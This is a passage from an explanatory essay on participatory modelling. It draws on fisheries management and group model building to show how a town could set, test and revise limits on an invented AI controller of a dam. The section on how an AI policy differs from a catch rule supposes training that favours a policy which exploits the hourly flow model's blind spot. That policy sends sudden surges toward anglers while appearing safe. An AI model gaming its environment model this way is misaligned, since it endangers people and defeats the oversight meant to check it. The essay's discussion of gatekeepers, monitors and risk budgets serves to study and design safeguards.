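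More people didn't always help. When the researchers averaged everyone's maps in a single step, larger samples did worse, which they attribute to biases that people in the same group pick up from each other. With the two-step method, larger samples did better. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), gives the errors for several methods, on a scale where 1 is the largest error of any group compared:

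| Pooling method | Error in structure | Error in behaviour | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Average of the three group averages | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Median of the three group averages | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The overall score of 0.65 is 1 minus the average of the two errors, so it doesn't mean the map was 65% accurate. The best pooled map had nearly the same structure as the scientists' map, but its error in behaviour was still 62% of the largest. The behaviour error matters more for a safety bound because a verifier calculates with a model's behaviour.

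The standard was also based on the scientists' opinion of pike rather than on measurements. German anglers must take a 30-hour course to get a licence, and 85% of the fisheries managers had further training in fisheries management, so some of the agreement may come from similar teaching. Aminpour and colleagues argue that their comparison is still sound because any flaw in the standard applies equally to all the maps. But a group that shares the scientists' mistakes would score as more accurate than it is. The researchers also don't know whether the result would hold where people disagree about what belongs in the system, as they do at the invented dam.

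The same team gave people more freedom in a study of striped bass in Massachusetts, *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021). According to an earlier version in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online. They had to include five factors and could choose the rest. A panel of fisheries scientists then rated each group's map and a map pooled from all three groups, without knowing which was which.

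| Map | Rating for structure | Rating for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| All three groups pooled | 65% | 75% |

These percentages are ratings on a seven-point scale, so 75% doesn't mean three-quarters of the map's predictions came true. The panel also judged about 20% of the pooled map's contents to be wrong, compared with 32% to 55% for the separate groups. Those figures combine missing and unnecessary factors, although the missing ones matter far more for a safety bound.

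The pooled map also contained more feedback loops and indirect effects than the researchers would expect by chance. This shows that the map is complex, but the fishery may not contain those loops. In the published version, the researchers used a stronger check, comparing group maps with an ecosystem model built for fishery management. The more diverse groups again did better.

A 2012 study of summer flounder by Steven Gray and colleagues had already combined the knowledge of different stakeholder groups and considered both the benefits and the limitations of diversity. Outside fisheries, *The Diversity Gap*, which examines whether diversity makes for better science, notes that quantitative studies often find that diversity has no effect on group knowledge, and sometimes that it has a negative one. It would therefore be risky to assume that mixing groups in a workshop at the dam will by itself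 produce a better model.

### Evaluations of group model building

Group model building has a longer record of evaluation, but few evaluations check whether the model was right. In *Group Model Building*, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 81 cases. They recorded whether participants liked the process, learned something, communicated well, reached agreement and committed to the results, and whether their organisation changed afterwards. They did not record whether the model was accurate. In more than three-quarters of the cases, the evidence came largely from clients' own reports, given individually or in group discussions. Few reports described negative results, which suggests that many failures went unpublished.

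Participants also had less influence on the equations than the name "group model building" suggests. Of 52 quantitative projects with people other than students, only 31 have reports mentioning that clients helped turn the diagram into a formal model. In nine of those, consultants wrote the equations and clients could suggest changes.

The three researchers later extended their review to 107 cases in *Group model building effectiveness* (2002). They found that evaluators had used such different methods that the results were hard to combine, and proposed guidelines for more standardised assessments. By 2016, when Scott, Cavana and Cameron published *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, there were at least 45 quantitative studies. These gave evidence that participants learn from the process and change their behaviour, and some evidence that it supports communication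 and consensus better than ordinary facilitation. Scott and colleagues still wanted researchers to add more objective measures to their surveys.

Even the evidence on learning is weaker when researchers test it strictly. Rouwette and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned from using a computer simulation, but a control group learned about as much by traditional means. (The participants ran a finished model and did not build one.)

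A council has good reasons to want learning and consensus, but a group can achieve both with a model that leaves out the culvert. Groups are also poor at using facts that only one member knows, such as those in the resident's log of blockages. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when members have different information and must combine it to find the best option. *Effectiveness of Group Model Building in discovering hidden profiles in strategic decision-making* describes how such groups share their information inefficiently and make worse decisions as a result.

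In a controlled experiment reported in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues scattered information in this way and measured the quality of the decisions. They had 26 groups of five students play the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine whose profits were falling, and gave each student different information depending on their department. In 13 groups, a facilitator helped the students draw a causal loop diagram, while the other 13 held an ordinary meeting chaired by a student. After an hour, each group chose its policies, and the researchers ran these through a simulation of the magazine.

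The groups that built models were not significantly more satisfied, and their decisions did not lead to significantly better results. People were more satisfied when their facilitator had more experience, but their results were no better. With only 26 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The groups also had only an hour, and the students had no knowledge of their own to contribute. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence that a group has found the best answer.

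### Good averages and missing hazards

Modellers who want a good average give unusual answers little influence, so that individual errors cancel out. If they are looking for hazards, they have to examine each unusual answer, because it may be the only report of a problem such as a blocked culvert.

In a study of bonefish in South Florida, it took far fewer people to estimate a group's average answer than to collect the full range of its answers. Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, used a survey in which 210 anglers and fishing guides rated the quality of the fishing at seven dates between 1975 and 2015. The average from 20 randomly chosen people was typically within 7% of the average from all 210. But 20 people gave only half of the different answers in the survey, and it took about 130 to get all of them. A random group of 20 also had only a 64% chance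 of including anyone who could rate the fishing in 1975.

Jones and colleagues measured error against the crowd's own average, so the 7% shows how well a small group represents a large one. It doesn't show how well either group knows the fish, although the decline the anglers reported matches other data for the region. Different ratings aren't the same as different hazards, but the arithmetic is similar. If 1% of a town's people know about a hazard, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing it. A sample of 130 has a 27% chance of missing it. The team would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of finding it, so visiting the people who live beside the drains would be much quicker.

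Pooling people's maps can remove what one person knows, even when the right person takes part. Suppose the operator, the farmers and the residents at the dam each draw a map. All three maps include an arrow from rain to street water, but only the residents' map includes one from blockage to street water. The weights below are invented, and a missing arrow counts as 0.

| Pooling rule | Rain to street water (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | Blockage to street water (0, 0, 0.8) |
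|---|---|---|
| Average of all three groups | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Average of the groups that drew the arrow | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0 |
| Highest weight | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The four rules give nearly the same result for rain, but the median removes the culvert. The average of all three groups keeps it, though at a weight below the 0.33 that counted as strong in the pike study. In that study, the median did best because it filtered out the peculiarities of single groups. Aminpour and colleagues found that their two-step method kept common factors from crowding out specialised ones as the sample grew. But with three groups, the median keeps an arrow only if it appears in at least two of the group maps.

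Knowledge that only one group has seems to be common. *Development and analyses of stakeholder driven conceptual models* reports on 29 maps of fisheries in the US Caribbean, built with more than 230 people from seven stakeholder groups. Each group named several important parts of the system that no other group named. Taking the median across the seven groups would delete any arrow that fewer than four of them had drawn.

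A team can avoid this conflict by using the same maps twice. It can pool them to describe how the river usually behaves, and separately list every cause of flooding that anyone drew. The list will contain mistakes, but an inspector can check most of the causes with little effort. The team should remove a cause only after someone has looked into it, even if only one person drew it.

There is hardly any evidence on rare and extreme events. None of these studies counted how many real hazards a pooled model contained. The 10,000 pike scenarios changed factors that were already on the maps, and the researchers scored the results by how well they agreed with the scientists. The striped bass panel judged the effects of gradual or familiar changes, such as warmer water and more poaching.

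A few studies have compared pooled knowledge with measurements. Jones and colleagues cite one in which estimates from 33 club anglers agreed well with data on the sizes of fish in their fishery. In another part of the dissertation, Aminpour Mohammadabadi reports that the views of fishing communities along the US Atlantic coast matched the measured pattern of disturbance from climate change. But anglers see the size of fish on every trip, while residents of a street that floods once in 25 years have very little experience to pool. Researchers could test more directly how well groups model rare events by finding models built before a flood or an accident and checking whether they included its cause.

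### Tests before relying on a model

None of these scores measure how good a town's own model is, so the team has to test it. One way is to keep some past events from the builders and see whether the model reproduces them. This is harder with residents than with software, because residents remember the floods they lived through. The team can instead hold back records the residents haven't seen, such as hourly river levels at the town bridge.

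The pattern of errors helps locate the fault. If the model overestimates every storm by about the same proportion, one of its numbers is probably wrong. If it fits most storms but fails badly in a few, it may lack a cause present only in those few. Passing the test is weaker evidence when the event is rare. At the dam, twenty years of records would contain only about four heavy autumn storms. If the culvert blocks in a quarter of such storms, there is a 32% chance that it stayed clear in all four, in which case the operator's model would pass despite leaving out the blockage.

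Extreme-condition tests don't need records. The modellers set the inputs to their limits and check whether the results are physically possible. With no rain and the gates closed, the street should stay dry, and doubling the heaviest rain on record should never lower the water. The logistic version of the residents' fuzzy cognitive map would fail, since it gives street water a value of 0.60 without any rain. A failure shows that a rule is wrong or that the modellers have used it outside the range where it holds. The team should also try a storm that arrives when the reservoir is full and one during which a gate jams. If the model has no input for a jammed gate, the test has exposed an omission.

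An engineer who hasn't seen the group's model can build a second one to answer the same question. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the team knows where to look but not which model to believe. Scoring the group's model by how closely it matches the engineer's would be a mistake. Suppose the engineer's map has ten strong arrows, and the residents' map has the same ten plus two for the culvert. By the measure in the pike study, the two extra arrows lower the match from 100% to 83%, even though they make the residents' map better. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right if the engineer and the group relied on the same reports.

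Participants can also test the model's scenarios. The modellers run the model thousands of times, show people some of the floods it produces, including unusual ones, and ask which could never happen. They also ask people which floods and near misses they remember, and use software to search for any sequence of events in the model that would lead to each one.

A model that can't produce a flood that really happened is not an over-approximation, so the modellers should act on every credible memory of a flood that the model can't reproduce. If the model produces an impossible flood, it allows too much, but the bound can still hold. The modellers should delete a scenario only when there is a physical reason it can't occur, since people may call a flood impossible simply because they have never seen one like it.

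The team also needs reviewers who didn't help build the model, such as the crew that maintains the gates or residents of another valley with a similar dam. These reviewers should list the hazards they expect before seeing the model, so that it doesn't limit their thinking. If they name real hazards that the builders missed, the team probably invited too narrow a group, and the model may be missing other hazards too.

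The overlap between the builders' and reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both groups missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the builders list 12 real hazards and the reviewers list 10, with 6 on both lists, then the reviewers found half of the builders' hazards. If they also found half of all hazards, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 between them, so about 4 are on neither list.

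This estimate is usually too low, because the hazards that are easiest to notice tend to appear on both lists. If the lists were identical, the estimate would imply that no hazards were missing, even if both lists left out gate jams because nobody in either group had ever seen one.

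## Setting, testing and revising the AI system's limits

A town that has built and tested its models can use them to decide what an AI system may do. Fisheries managers have done something similar for decades through management strategy evaluation, in which they test a rule for setting catches on several simulated fisheries before any boat has to follow it. De Oliveira, Kell and colleagues explain in *Managing without best predictions* that managers need simulations because large experiments on real fish stocks are almost impossible. A town needs them for the same reason, since it can't experiment with real floods.

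### How managers test a catch rule

According to the fisheries scientist Doug Butterworth, the International Whaling Commission pioneered management strategy evaluation. Scientists traditionally made one "best" assessment of a stock and used it to set the catch. With management strategy evaluation, they look for a rule that gives acceptable results across several models, any of which might be right. Each step has a counterpart in the invented dam example.

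| Step | In a fishery | For the AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on objectives | Leave enough herring for boats and seabirds | Keep streets and fields dry, protect anglers, store water |
| Choose performance measures | Share of years in which the stock is too small | Predicates in the safety specification, such as StreetFlood |
| Build alternative models | Several simulated fisheries | The operator's, farmers' and residents' environment models |
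| Propose candidate rules | Formulas that turn a stock estimate into a catch | Policies for the gates |
| Test them | Simulate every rule on every model | The verifier bounds each policy's risk in every model |
| Choose | Managers weigh the trade-offs | The council picks a policy that meets every limit |

The simulation runs in a loop, described in Pew Charitable Trusts (2019). The model of the fishery produces data with realistic errors, and simulated managers use those data to estimate the stock. They then apply the rule, the simulated boats may exceed their quota, and the resulting catch changes the stock for the next round. The rule therefore has to work even when the data are poor and boats do not fully comply.

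The dam's developers could copy both features. Their gauges sometimes misread the river, and their gates sometimes jam. Routinely asking how an order might fail would have shown that all three groups' models left out gate jams.

A simulation samples only some of what might happen, while a verifier's bound has to cover everything the model allows. For events with known probabilities, sampling is often enough. If a policy goes through 300 independent simulated years without a flood, the developers can be 95% confident that its yearly flood chance in that model is below 1%. But if the model allows anglers to be on the gravel banks at any time, without giving a probability, the developers can't sample when anglers will be there and need a proof.

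The main challenges that Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) identify in *Management strategy evaluation* include defining the objectives, ranking the models by plausibility, and helping decision-makers interpret the results. Of these three, only ranking the models is mostly a scientific task.

### Rules that managers adopted

The New England herring rule fits in a few lines. Let B be the weight of spawning fish as a fraction of the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, and F the fishing rate as a fraction of the rate that gives that catch. Then

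F = 0.8 if B is at least 0.5

F = 2 × (B − 0.1) if B is between 0.1 and 0.5

F = 0 if B is below 0.1.

The New England Fishery Management Council (2016) asked participants in its first public workshop to recommend objectives, measures and rules for testing. It later hired two University of Massachusetts Dartmouth researchers to turn the results into decision tables and pictures (UMass Dartmouth, *Sustaining Atlantic herring populations through examining alternative fishery methods*). Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth (2007) treat presenting results as one of the main difficulties, because a council can't choose sensibly from results it doesn't understand.

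Some people feared that intense fishing would empty small areas of sea. The simulations couldn't represent that harm, so a separate measure addressed it. According to ASMFC (2025), an interstate fisheries commission, the same package banned midwater trawling within 12 nautical miles of the coast from Canada to Connecticut, and within 20 miles off eastern Cape Cod. A federal court struck down the ban in 2022, removing the protection against the harm that the models had left out, while the catch rule survived.

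Users can also start the process themselves. In 2006 the Pelagic Regional Advisory Council, an EU advisory body in which the fishing industry holds two-thirds of the seats, wanted a long-term plan for western horse mackerel. The European Commission had other priorities, so the council recruited six scientists directly. *Participatory Modelling* (Hegland and Wilson, 2008) follows the work, which led to a plan that took effect in 2008.

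The scientists had catch records and a survey of fish eggs every three years, but no reliable estimate of the stock's size. The industry had a strong reason to cooperate, because the Commission was leaning towards a 15% cut in the 2007 catch limit and said it might drop the cut if the effort was genuine. The Commission kept the limit at 150,000 tonnes. Despite this incentive, the scientists' first questionnaire to the industry got little or no response, and much of the discussion took place in meetings.

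Participants generally judged the process a success. Most industry representatives came from companies with large modern vessels, and they tended to agree with each other about management. Similarly, a dam operator could easily reach agreement by inviting only people whose land would not flood.

### A year of meetings on Western Baltic herring

Agreement was harder to keep in the western Baltic. Western Baltic herring mix with North Sea herring on the fishing grounds, and a single catch limit covers the mixture. Two advisory councils represented different fisheries in different areas. When the European Commission asked for a long-term plan, scientists from the JAKFISH project worked on one with stakeholders for a year.

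Röckmann and colleagues report that the scientists had intended to build an innovative model of how the stocks mix and where the fleets fish, but gave this up and concentrated on explaining and testing the kind of plan the Commission wanted. The scientists and stakeholders spent most of the year getting to know each other and framing the problem. They chose the scenarios and criteria together, and the scientists ran the simulations.

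The simulations included random errors in the number of young fish, in the stock estimate and in how closely boats kept to the quota. For uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities, the scientists used three pedigree matrices, which are tables that score each assumption or data source by the quality of the knowledge behind it. An expert's guess scores near the bottom. At the dam, a resident's log of blockages would score higher than someone's guess at how long a blockage lasts, even if both entered the model as equally precise numbers.

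The matrices, questionnaires and meetings together revealed three major issues, including a lack of trust in the stock assessment. The scientists found that the matrices helped them understand each other. Stakeholders who already followed the scientific advice learned little from the matrices, and anyone else would need a lot of explanation to understand them.

The group recognised a fourth issue, the effect of cod numbers on how many herring die naturally, but left it out because the scientists couldn't quantify it. Leaving it out may be reasonable when managers want a workable plan. For a safety bound, the modellers should instead use the worst plausible value for the effect.

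The stakeholders eventually agreed on one catch rule and sent it to the Commission. They had not settled how to share the catch between areas and fleets, but this became clear only later. A larger workshop took up that dispute, and the plan was still not in force when Röckmann and colleagues published their account in 2012. They concluded that groups should discuss politically sensitive questions early, including those that seem to fall outside the model.

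A similar question arises with the dam. All three groups might accept a policy that keeps the reservoir low in autumn but disagree about who gives up the lost water. The farmers would have irrigated with it, and the operator would have used it to generate electricity to sell. Limits on flooding don't settle that disagreement, and a group that feels cheated may withdraw its support for the whole arrangement.

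### Where an AI policy differs from a catch rule

Nobody can work out on paper how a neural network will move gates every hour, the way a fisher who knows the stock estimate can work out the herring limit. Training also searches through a huge number of policies and keeps those that score best in the model of the environment, including any that score well because that model is wrong.

Suppose the environment model calculates the river's flow once an hour. A policy that opens the gates wide for ten minutes and then closes them releases little water over the hour, so the model shows only a small rise. But the anglers on the gravel banks would face a sudden surge. If short releases saved water, training could favour this policy even if nobody intended it.

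Chance can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose 200 policies each have a true flood risk of 2% a year. If the developers test each on 300 simulated years, about 12 will have two floods or fewer and appear to have a risk below 1%. Fresh simulations would show that most of these 12 are riskier than they appeared, but they wouldn't reveal the surge, because every run uses the same hourly time step.

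The reviewers should therefore keep some models that the developers never use in training, such as one that follows the river minute by minute. They can also limit the policy with a simple rule, such as a maximum distance the gates can move in ten minutes. Anglers can read such a rule and the verifier can check it, even if the policy itself stays opaque.

AI developers also work faster than fisheries councils. The herring council began its amendment in 2014, and the new rule took effect in February 2021. A developer might want to replace the dam's neural network several times in that period. The town could reuse its agreed objectives, measures and models for each replacement, so most of the slow work would happen once. But it should test every new version in full as a new candidate, even those the developer calls minor updates.

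### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes. That paper found no AI developer that explicitly set its risk tolerance in a comparable way, and it advised developers to consult the public and regulators. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without thresholds that society has accepted, developers can use the language of safety engineering while following weaker or unverifiable standards.

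A single percentage is also a crude limit. If StreetFlood covers both a wet doorstep and a drowning, a 1% limit treats them alike. Engineers in fields such as nuclear energy use F–N curves to separate them. N is a number of deaths, and F(N) is how often per year accidents kill at least that many people. A common form of limit is

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ,

where C sets the overall strictness and a sets how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents.

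Suppose C is one in 1,000 per year. One policy leads to an accident that kills one person every 1,000 years on average, and another leads to one that kills 100 people every 100,000 years. Both average 0.001 deaths a year, and both meet the limit if a is 1. If a is 2, the limit for 100 deaths falls to one in ten million per year, and the second policy exceeds it by a factor of 100. The choice of a therefore depends on whether people think one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than 100 separate deaths. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for ways to elicit such curves from society and adapt them to high-stakes AI.

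An F–N curve for the whole valley doesn't show who bears the risk. A controller could reduce flooding in most of the town while increasing it beside the culvert, and the total would still improve. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) calls this a "risk subsidy", a term from Koopman and Widen. The council can guard against it by setting a limit for each street as well as one for the town.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make an AI system's overall risk unacceptable. For the dam, it seems that one should, because dry streets elsewhere don't compensate a household whose own street floods.

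Deliberation could help a town choose these limits. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, argues that citizens' assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is willing to bear. The AI & Democracy Foundation doesn't appear to have published results yet from its deliberative work for ARIA. An assembly would probably find scenarios easier to discuss than curves. One scenario might be "Water enters ground-floor bedrooms at night, about once in 250 years." This combines a description of the harm with a probability, as the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends while full quantification remains difficult.

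### Combining different tolerances

People may still disagree after deliberating. Suppose five representatives each state the highest yearly chance of flooding they would accept: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The average is 1.7% and the median is 1%. If the last person says 20% instead of 5%, the average rises to 4.7% but the median stays the same. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* discusses using medians to set thresholds, which limits the influence of extreme and strategic answers.

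The median also ignores how much each person has to lose. If most of the town lives on a hill and would accept 5%, the median is 5%, whatever the households beside the culvert think. ARIA's project on aggregating safety preferences addresses this directly. Besides the proportional veto for minorities, Dong and colleagues propose a version that grows stronger when an option has less support. If S is the number of people in a group, A the number of voters who accept an option, and b the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it, the group can block the option if none of them accepts it and

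S / A > 1 − b.

Suppose 20 of 100 voters live beside the culvert, and the town is considering ten limits: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 5%. The 20 always prefer a lower limit and accept nothing above 0.5%. If the other 80 accept everything, S/A is 0.25 for any limit above 0.5%. The 20 prefer eight of the ten options to 3%, so 1 − b is 0.2, which is less than S/A, and they can block 3%. They can also block 5%, but not 2%, for which 1 − b is 0.3. If only 50 of the other voters accept 2%, S/A rises to 0.4 and the 20 can block 2% too.

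On five datasets, this rule never accepted an option that fewer than half the voters approved, and it always respected the proportional veto. Majority approval alone violated the proportional veto in 50 of 319 votes on AI responses to ethical prompts and in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a kidney. The proportional veto alone accepted a candidate without majority approval in all nine political elections.

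The rule's results depend on the list of options, a weakness that matters for numerical limits. If someone added ten limits below 0.1% to the town's list, the 20 households could also block 1.5% and 2%, even though nobody's views had changed. The council would have to agree on the list before anyone votes. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters answer honestly, and leave strategic voting for later work.

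The same project has produced *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which uses voting theory to analyze how two methods of training AI on people's preferences combine those preferences. The paper doesn't provide a way to set a flood limit.

The voting rule reviewers use also affects how cautious they are. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds that groups that need unanimous approval are more cautious than groups in which any one member can approve a project. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of approving an unsafe policy. The policy has a 0.1% chance of passing if all three must approve it, and a 27% chance if one approval is enough. Requiring unanimity also blocks more safe policies. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a safe policy, the group rejects it 49%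 of the time.

### Blocking actions that use up the risk

A gatekeeper can enforce a limit on a policy that nobody understands, as long as it checks every action before the gates move and has something safe to do instead. At the dam, the operator's old routine could be the alternative. Let V(s) be the chance of a street flood by the end of the year if the routine runs the gates from state s onwards. If the AI system proposes action a, the extra risk is

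d = (expected value of V after action a) − V(s).

Suppose the routine alone has a 0.4% chance of flooding the street in a year. The gatekeeper adds up the extra risk from each hour's action. If the next action would take the total above 0.6%, the gatekeeper returns the gates to the routine for the rest of the year. Following the routine adds no extra risk, so the yearly chance of a flood is at most 0.4% + 0.6% = 1%, whatever the AI system proposes.

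Some actions reduce the risk and have a negative d, which the gatekeeper should count as zero. Otherwise, the AI system could build up credit through actions that are safe only in the model. But if the culvert is missing from the model, both V and d will be too low, and the 1% bound won't hold.

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, tested a different kind of gatekeeper in simulated traffic. Each gatekeeper estimated the collective risk to nearby vehicles and intervened in its own vehicle's driving when necessary. The fleet became safer even when only a small share of vehicles had gatekeepers. The people setting the rules only had to specify which outcomes they preferred. Because the traffic was entirely simulated, the experiment is limited evidence about gatekeepers on real roads.

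### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A gatekeeper relies on the model to check actions, so the town also needs a run-time monitor to check whether the model still matches the river. Fisheries managers have a comparable safeguard, the "exceptional circumstances" clause. They normally have to follow the agreed rule even when they dislike the catch it gives. The clause sets out when they may depart from it, for example when a survey result falls outside the range the simulations produced or a source of data has stopped. For southern bluefin tuna, scientists check every year whether such circumstances exist, judge how serious they are and recommend a response.

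Managers have to write the clause before they know the next result. A good clause includes numbers, because managers can use a vague one to escape any limit they find inconvenient.

Suppose that river measurements have ruled out the farmers' higher flows, and the council has fitted a better grille to the culvert. All three groups now agree that debris will block it in 10% of autumn storms of any size. The town adopts the cautious policy, which lowers the reservoir before each forecast storm. If k is the blockage rate, the yearly chance of a street flood is

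0.2 × (0.01 + 0.14k),

which gives 0.5% at the agreed rate. The policy breaks the 1% limit once k exceeds about 29%.

The monitor should count blockages in all autumn storms, because 20 heavy ones would take about a century to arrive. With four autumn storms a year, 20 take five years. If each storm has an independent 10% chance of blocking the culvert, the town can expect two blockages. The chance of at least m is

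P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 20,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j storms cause blockages.

| Blockages that trigger a review | False alarm if the rate is 10% | Chance of a trigger if the rate is 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13.3% | 87% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 72% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 53% |

Five blockages in 20 storms is a reasonable trigger for a formal review, because the false-alarm probability is 4.3%. The review should begin as soon as the fifth blockage occurs, even if that is in the eighth storm. Starting early doesn't increase the false-alarm probability, since any run that reaches five early will still have at least five after 20 storms. The town could send an inspector after the fourth blockage, because an unnecessary inspection costs little.

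At a true rate of 29%, the trigger would still miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. If the town starts a new count after every 20 storms, the chance of at least one false alarm in five counts rises to about 20%. Blockages may not be independent, because a landowner who leaves cut timber beside the stream could cause several in one autumn. That would make false alarms more common, but the town would still want to find the timber.

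Some observations should trigger a review the first time they occur. For example, if the model rules out water reaching the street while the culvert is clear, a single such flood should be enough. The monitor also needs a rule for missing data, because a broken camera records no blockages and the town could mistake that for a clear culvert.

### Reopening the model

The herring council's proposal allowed it to modify its rule later through either a full amendment or a simpler procedure called a framework adjustment, according to Saving Seafood, a fishing-industry news site. The council also asked the public to comment on the evaluation process itself (Saving Seafood, 2019).

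The council soon had to write a rebuilding plan for the herring stock. According to Saving Seafood, the council considered using the new rule or replacing it with a constant fishing rate for five or seven years. Managers can still reconsider a rule after it has been evaluated, but the evaluation gives them results to compare with the alternative.

At the dam, anyone affected should be able to request a review by presenting evidence that the model is wrong, and the independent reviewers should have to reply in writing. The council can let the reviewers tighten a limit temporarily while they investigate. Loosening a limit should require the full process, including new tests on every model. Otherwise the operator could reopen the question after each dry autumn, when people have half forgotten why they wanted the limit.

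The version control planned in ARIA's programme would record changes to a model or specification as "patches". After a patch, the old proof certificate no longer applies to the current model, so the verifier has to run again.

For the dam, the record might look like this:

| Version | Change to the blockage rate | Reason | Yearly flood chance under the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set at 25% of heavy storms | Resident's log | 0.9% |
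| 2 | Lowered to 10% | Council fitted a new grille | 0.5% |
| 3 | Raised to 25%, with an upper value of 46% | Five blockages in 20 storms | 0.9%, or 1.5% at the upper value |

In version 3, the best estimate of the blockage rate is five in 20, or 25%, which keeps the policy within the limit. But the policy would break the limit if the true rate were 46%, and at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing five blockages or fewer. A cautious council would clear the grille more often, or hold the reservoir lower, until it had more data.

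## Projects that failed and why

Some participatory projects never get far enough for a council to use them to set a limit. Others produce a model that nobody uses, or a plan that people later blame for a disaster. In several cases, the trouble was visible early enough for the team to stop or change course.

### Modelling before there was a question

The JAKFISH project, which ran the two Baltic herring studies, also had a case on Norway lobster (*Nephrops norvegicus*) in the North Sea. The lobsters live in eight separate areas, but one catch limit covers them all. Boats can move between the areas, so the limit doesn't stop them from overfishing a single area. Members of a regional advisory council were drafting a long-term plan, partly to get the fishery certified as sustainable, and JAKFISH offered to help.

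Each group wanted something different. Fishers on small coastal boats wanted protection from bigger boats, whose crews wanted to keep fishing wherever they liked. Managers wanted a plan quickly. The scientists hoped to build a new kind of model that would track the lobsters by size, sex and area.

Röckmann and colleagues describe a project that was delayed from the start because the scientists were waiting for stakeholders to say what they wanted modelled, and the stakeholders didn't know what a model could answer. Staff changes at one institute caused further delays, and the scientists lost time trying to adapt software that didn't suit the problem. They also filled in pedigree matrices to score the quality of their knowledge, but never discussed them with the stakeholders, who were still arguing among themselves.

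Late in the project, the stakeholders used some of JAKFISH's money to organise meetings in several ports to agree on objectives and options. The project ended before anyone had modelled these, so there were no results to use. The scientists thought the case had missed its goals, but the stakeholders were much more positive and reported that fishers felt listened to. Both views are reasonable, because the meetings went well even though the options were never modelled. Röckmann and colleagues conclude that the scientists should have worked on the conflict between the fleets first, and that a team should start modelling only once it has established a goal and a need for a model.

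A team can sometimes find out with little effort that it has the wrong question. Sterling and colleagues describe a project to plan a stormwater park in a low-income community. The organisers meant to teach residents causal loop diagrams using traffic congestion as the example. When they prepared the exercise with a few key residents, they learned that the community had no congestion. They switched to household chores, and residents later drew a diagram of their own that changed the whole plan.

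### Models that grew too large

*The Role of Participatory Modeling in Landscape Approaches* (Sandker, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) compares six projects in Africa and Asia that tried to both protect wildlife and reduce poverty. The researchers used "throw-away" models, which help a group think through a problem and aren't kept for forecasting. Afterwards, 23 participants rated the projects.

| Landscape | Variables in the model | What happened |
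|---|---|---|
| Wasa Amenfi, Ghana | 178 | High ratings, and lessons about paying people to keep forests |
| Malinau, Indonesia | 297 | High ratings, and a district head took an interest in such payments |
| Chilimo, Ethiopia | 486 | High ratings, and an influence on national forest law |
| Namaqualand, South Africa | 526 | Low ratings |
| Subtropical Thicket, South Africa | 538 | Low ratings, and the researchers abandoned the model |
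| Sangha, Central Africa | 584 | High ratings for everything except impact |

The two projects that suffered most from complexity were in dry country. In one, in the Subtropical Thicket, researchers wanted to compare ways of scheduling conservation work. They spent about two person-months on a model that they planned to show to landowners later. They gave up because it needed too much data, would have been hard to explain, and could not be ready by the time the project had to act. The expert modelling therefore failed before any landowner had taken part.

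In Namaqualand, officials, conservation groups and researchers built a model together at a seven-day workshop in 2004. They wanted to compare mixes of communal farming, commercial farming and conservation, and to estimate what conservation would cost the people who farm communal land. The modellers then spent a year refining the model. Sandker and colleagues now think that simple spreadsheets would have been enough, because the participants already understood their problem and needed better figures.

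Sandker and colleagues point out that the models with the fewest variables got the highest ratings, but there are only six cases. A difference of 40 variables can hardly explain why Chilimo influenced a law while Namaqualand disappointed people. One Chilimo participant was already advising the government on its forest policy. The largest model, built for the Sangha, got good ratings for its structure and results. Size seems to do the most harm when participants can't follow the model or when a simpler tool would answer their question.

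### Results that nobody could use

The Sangha model covered a rainforest spanning Cameroon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Its builders wanted to know how conservation projects could improve people's livelihoods. Each yearly workshop had 20 to 25 participants, most of them from conservation organisations. In the model, these organisations' projects did almost nothing for local livelihoods unless local government became less corrupt.

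The model showed corruption as the main problem and may well have been right, but the participants who built it couldn't do much about corruption. It lay outside their mandate, and raising it might have damaged their relations with the governments they depended on. The subject first came up at the third workshop. The organisers later took the results to donors and members of parliament, but Sandker and colleagues report no impact.

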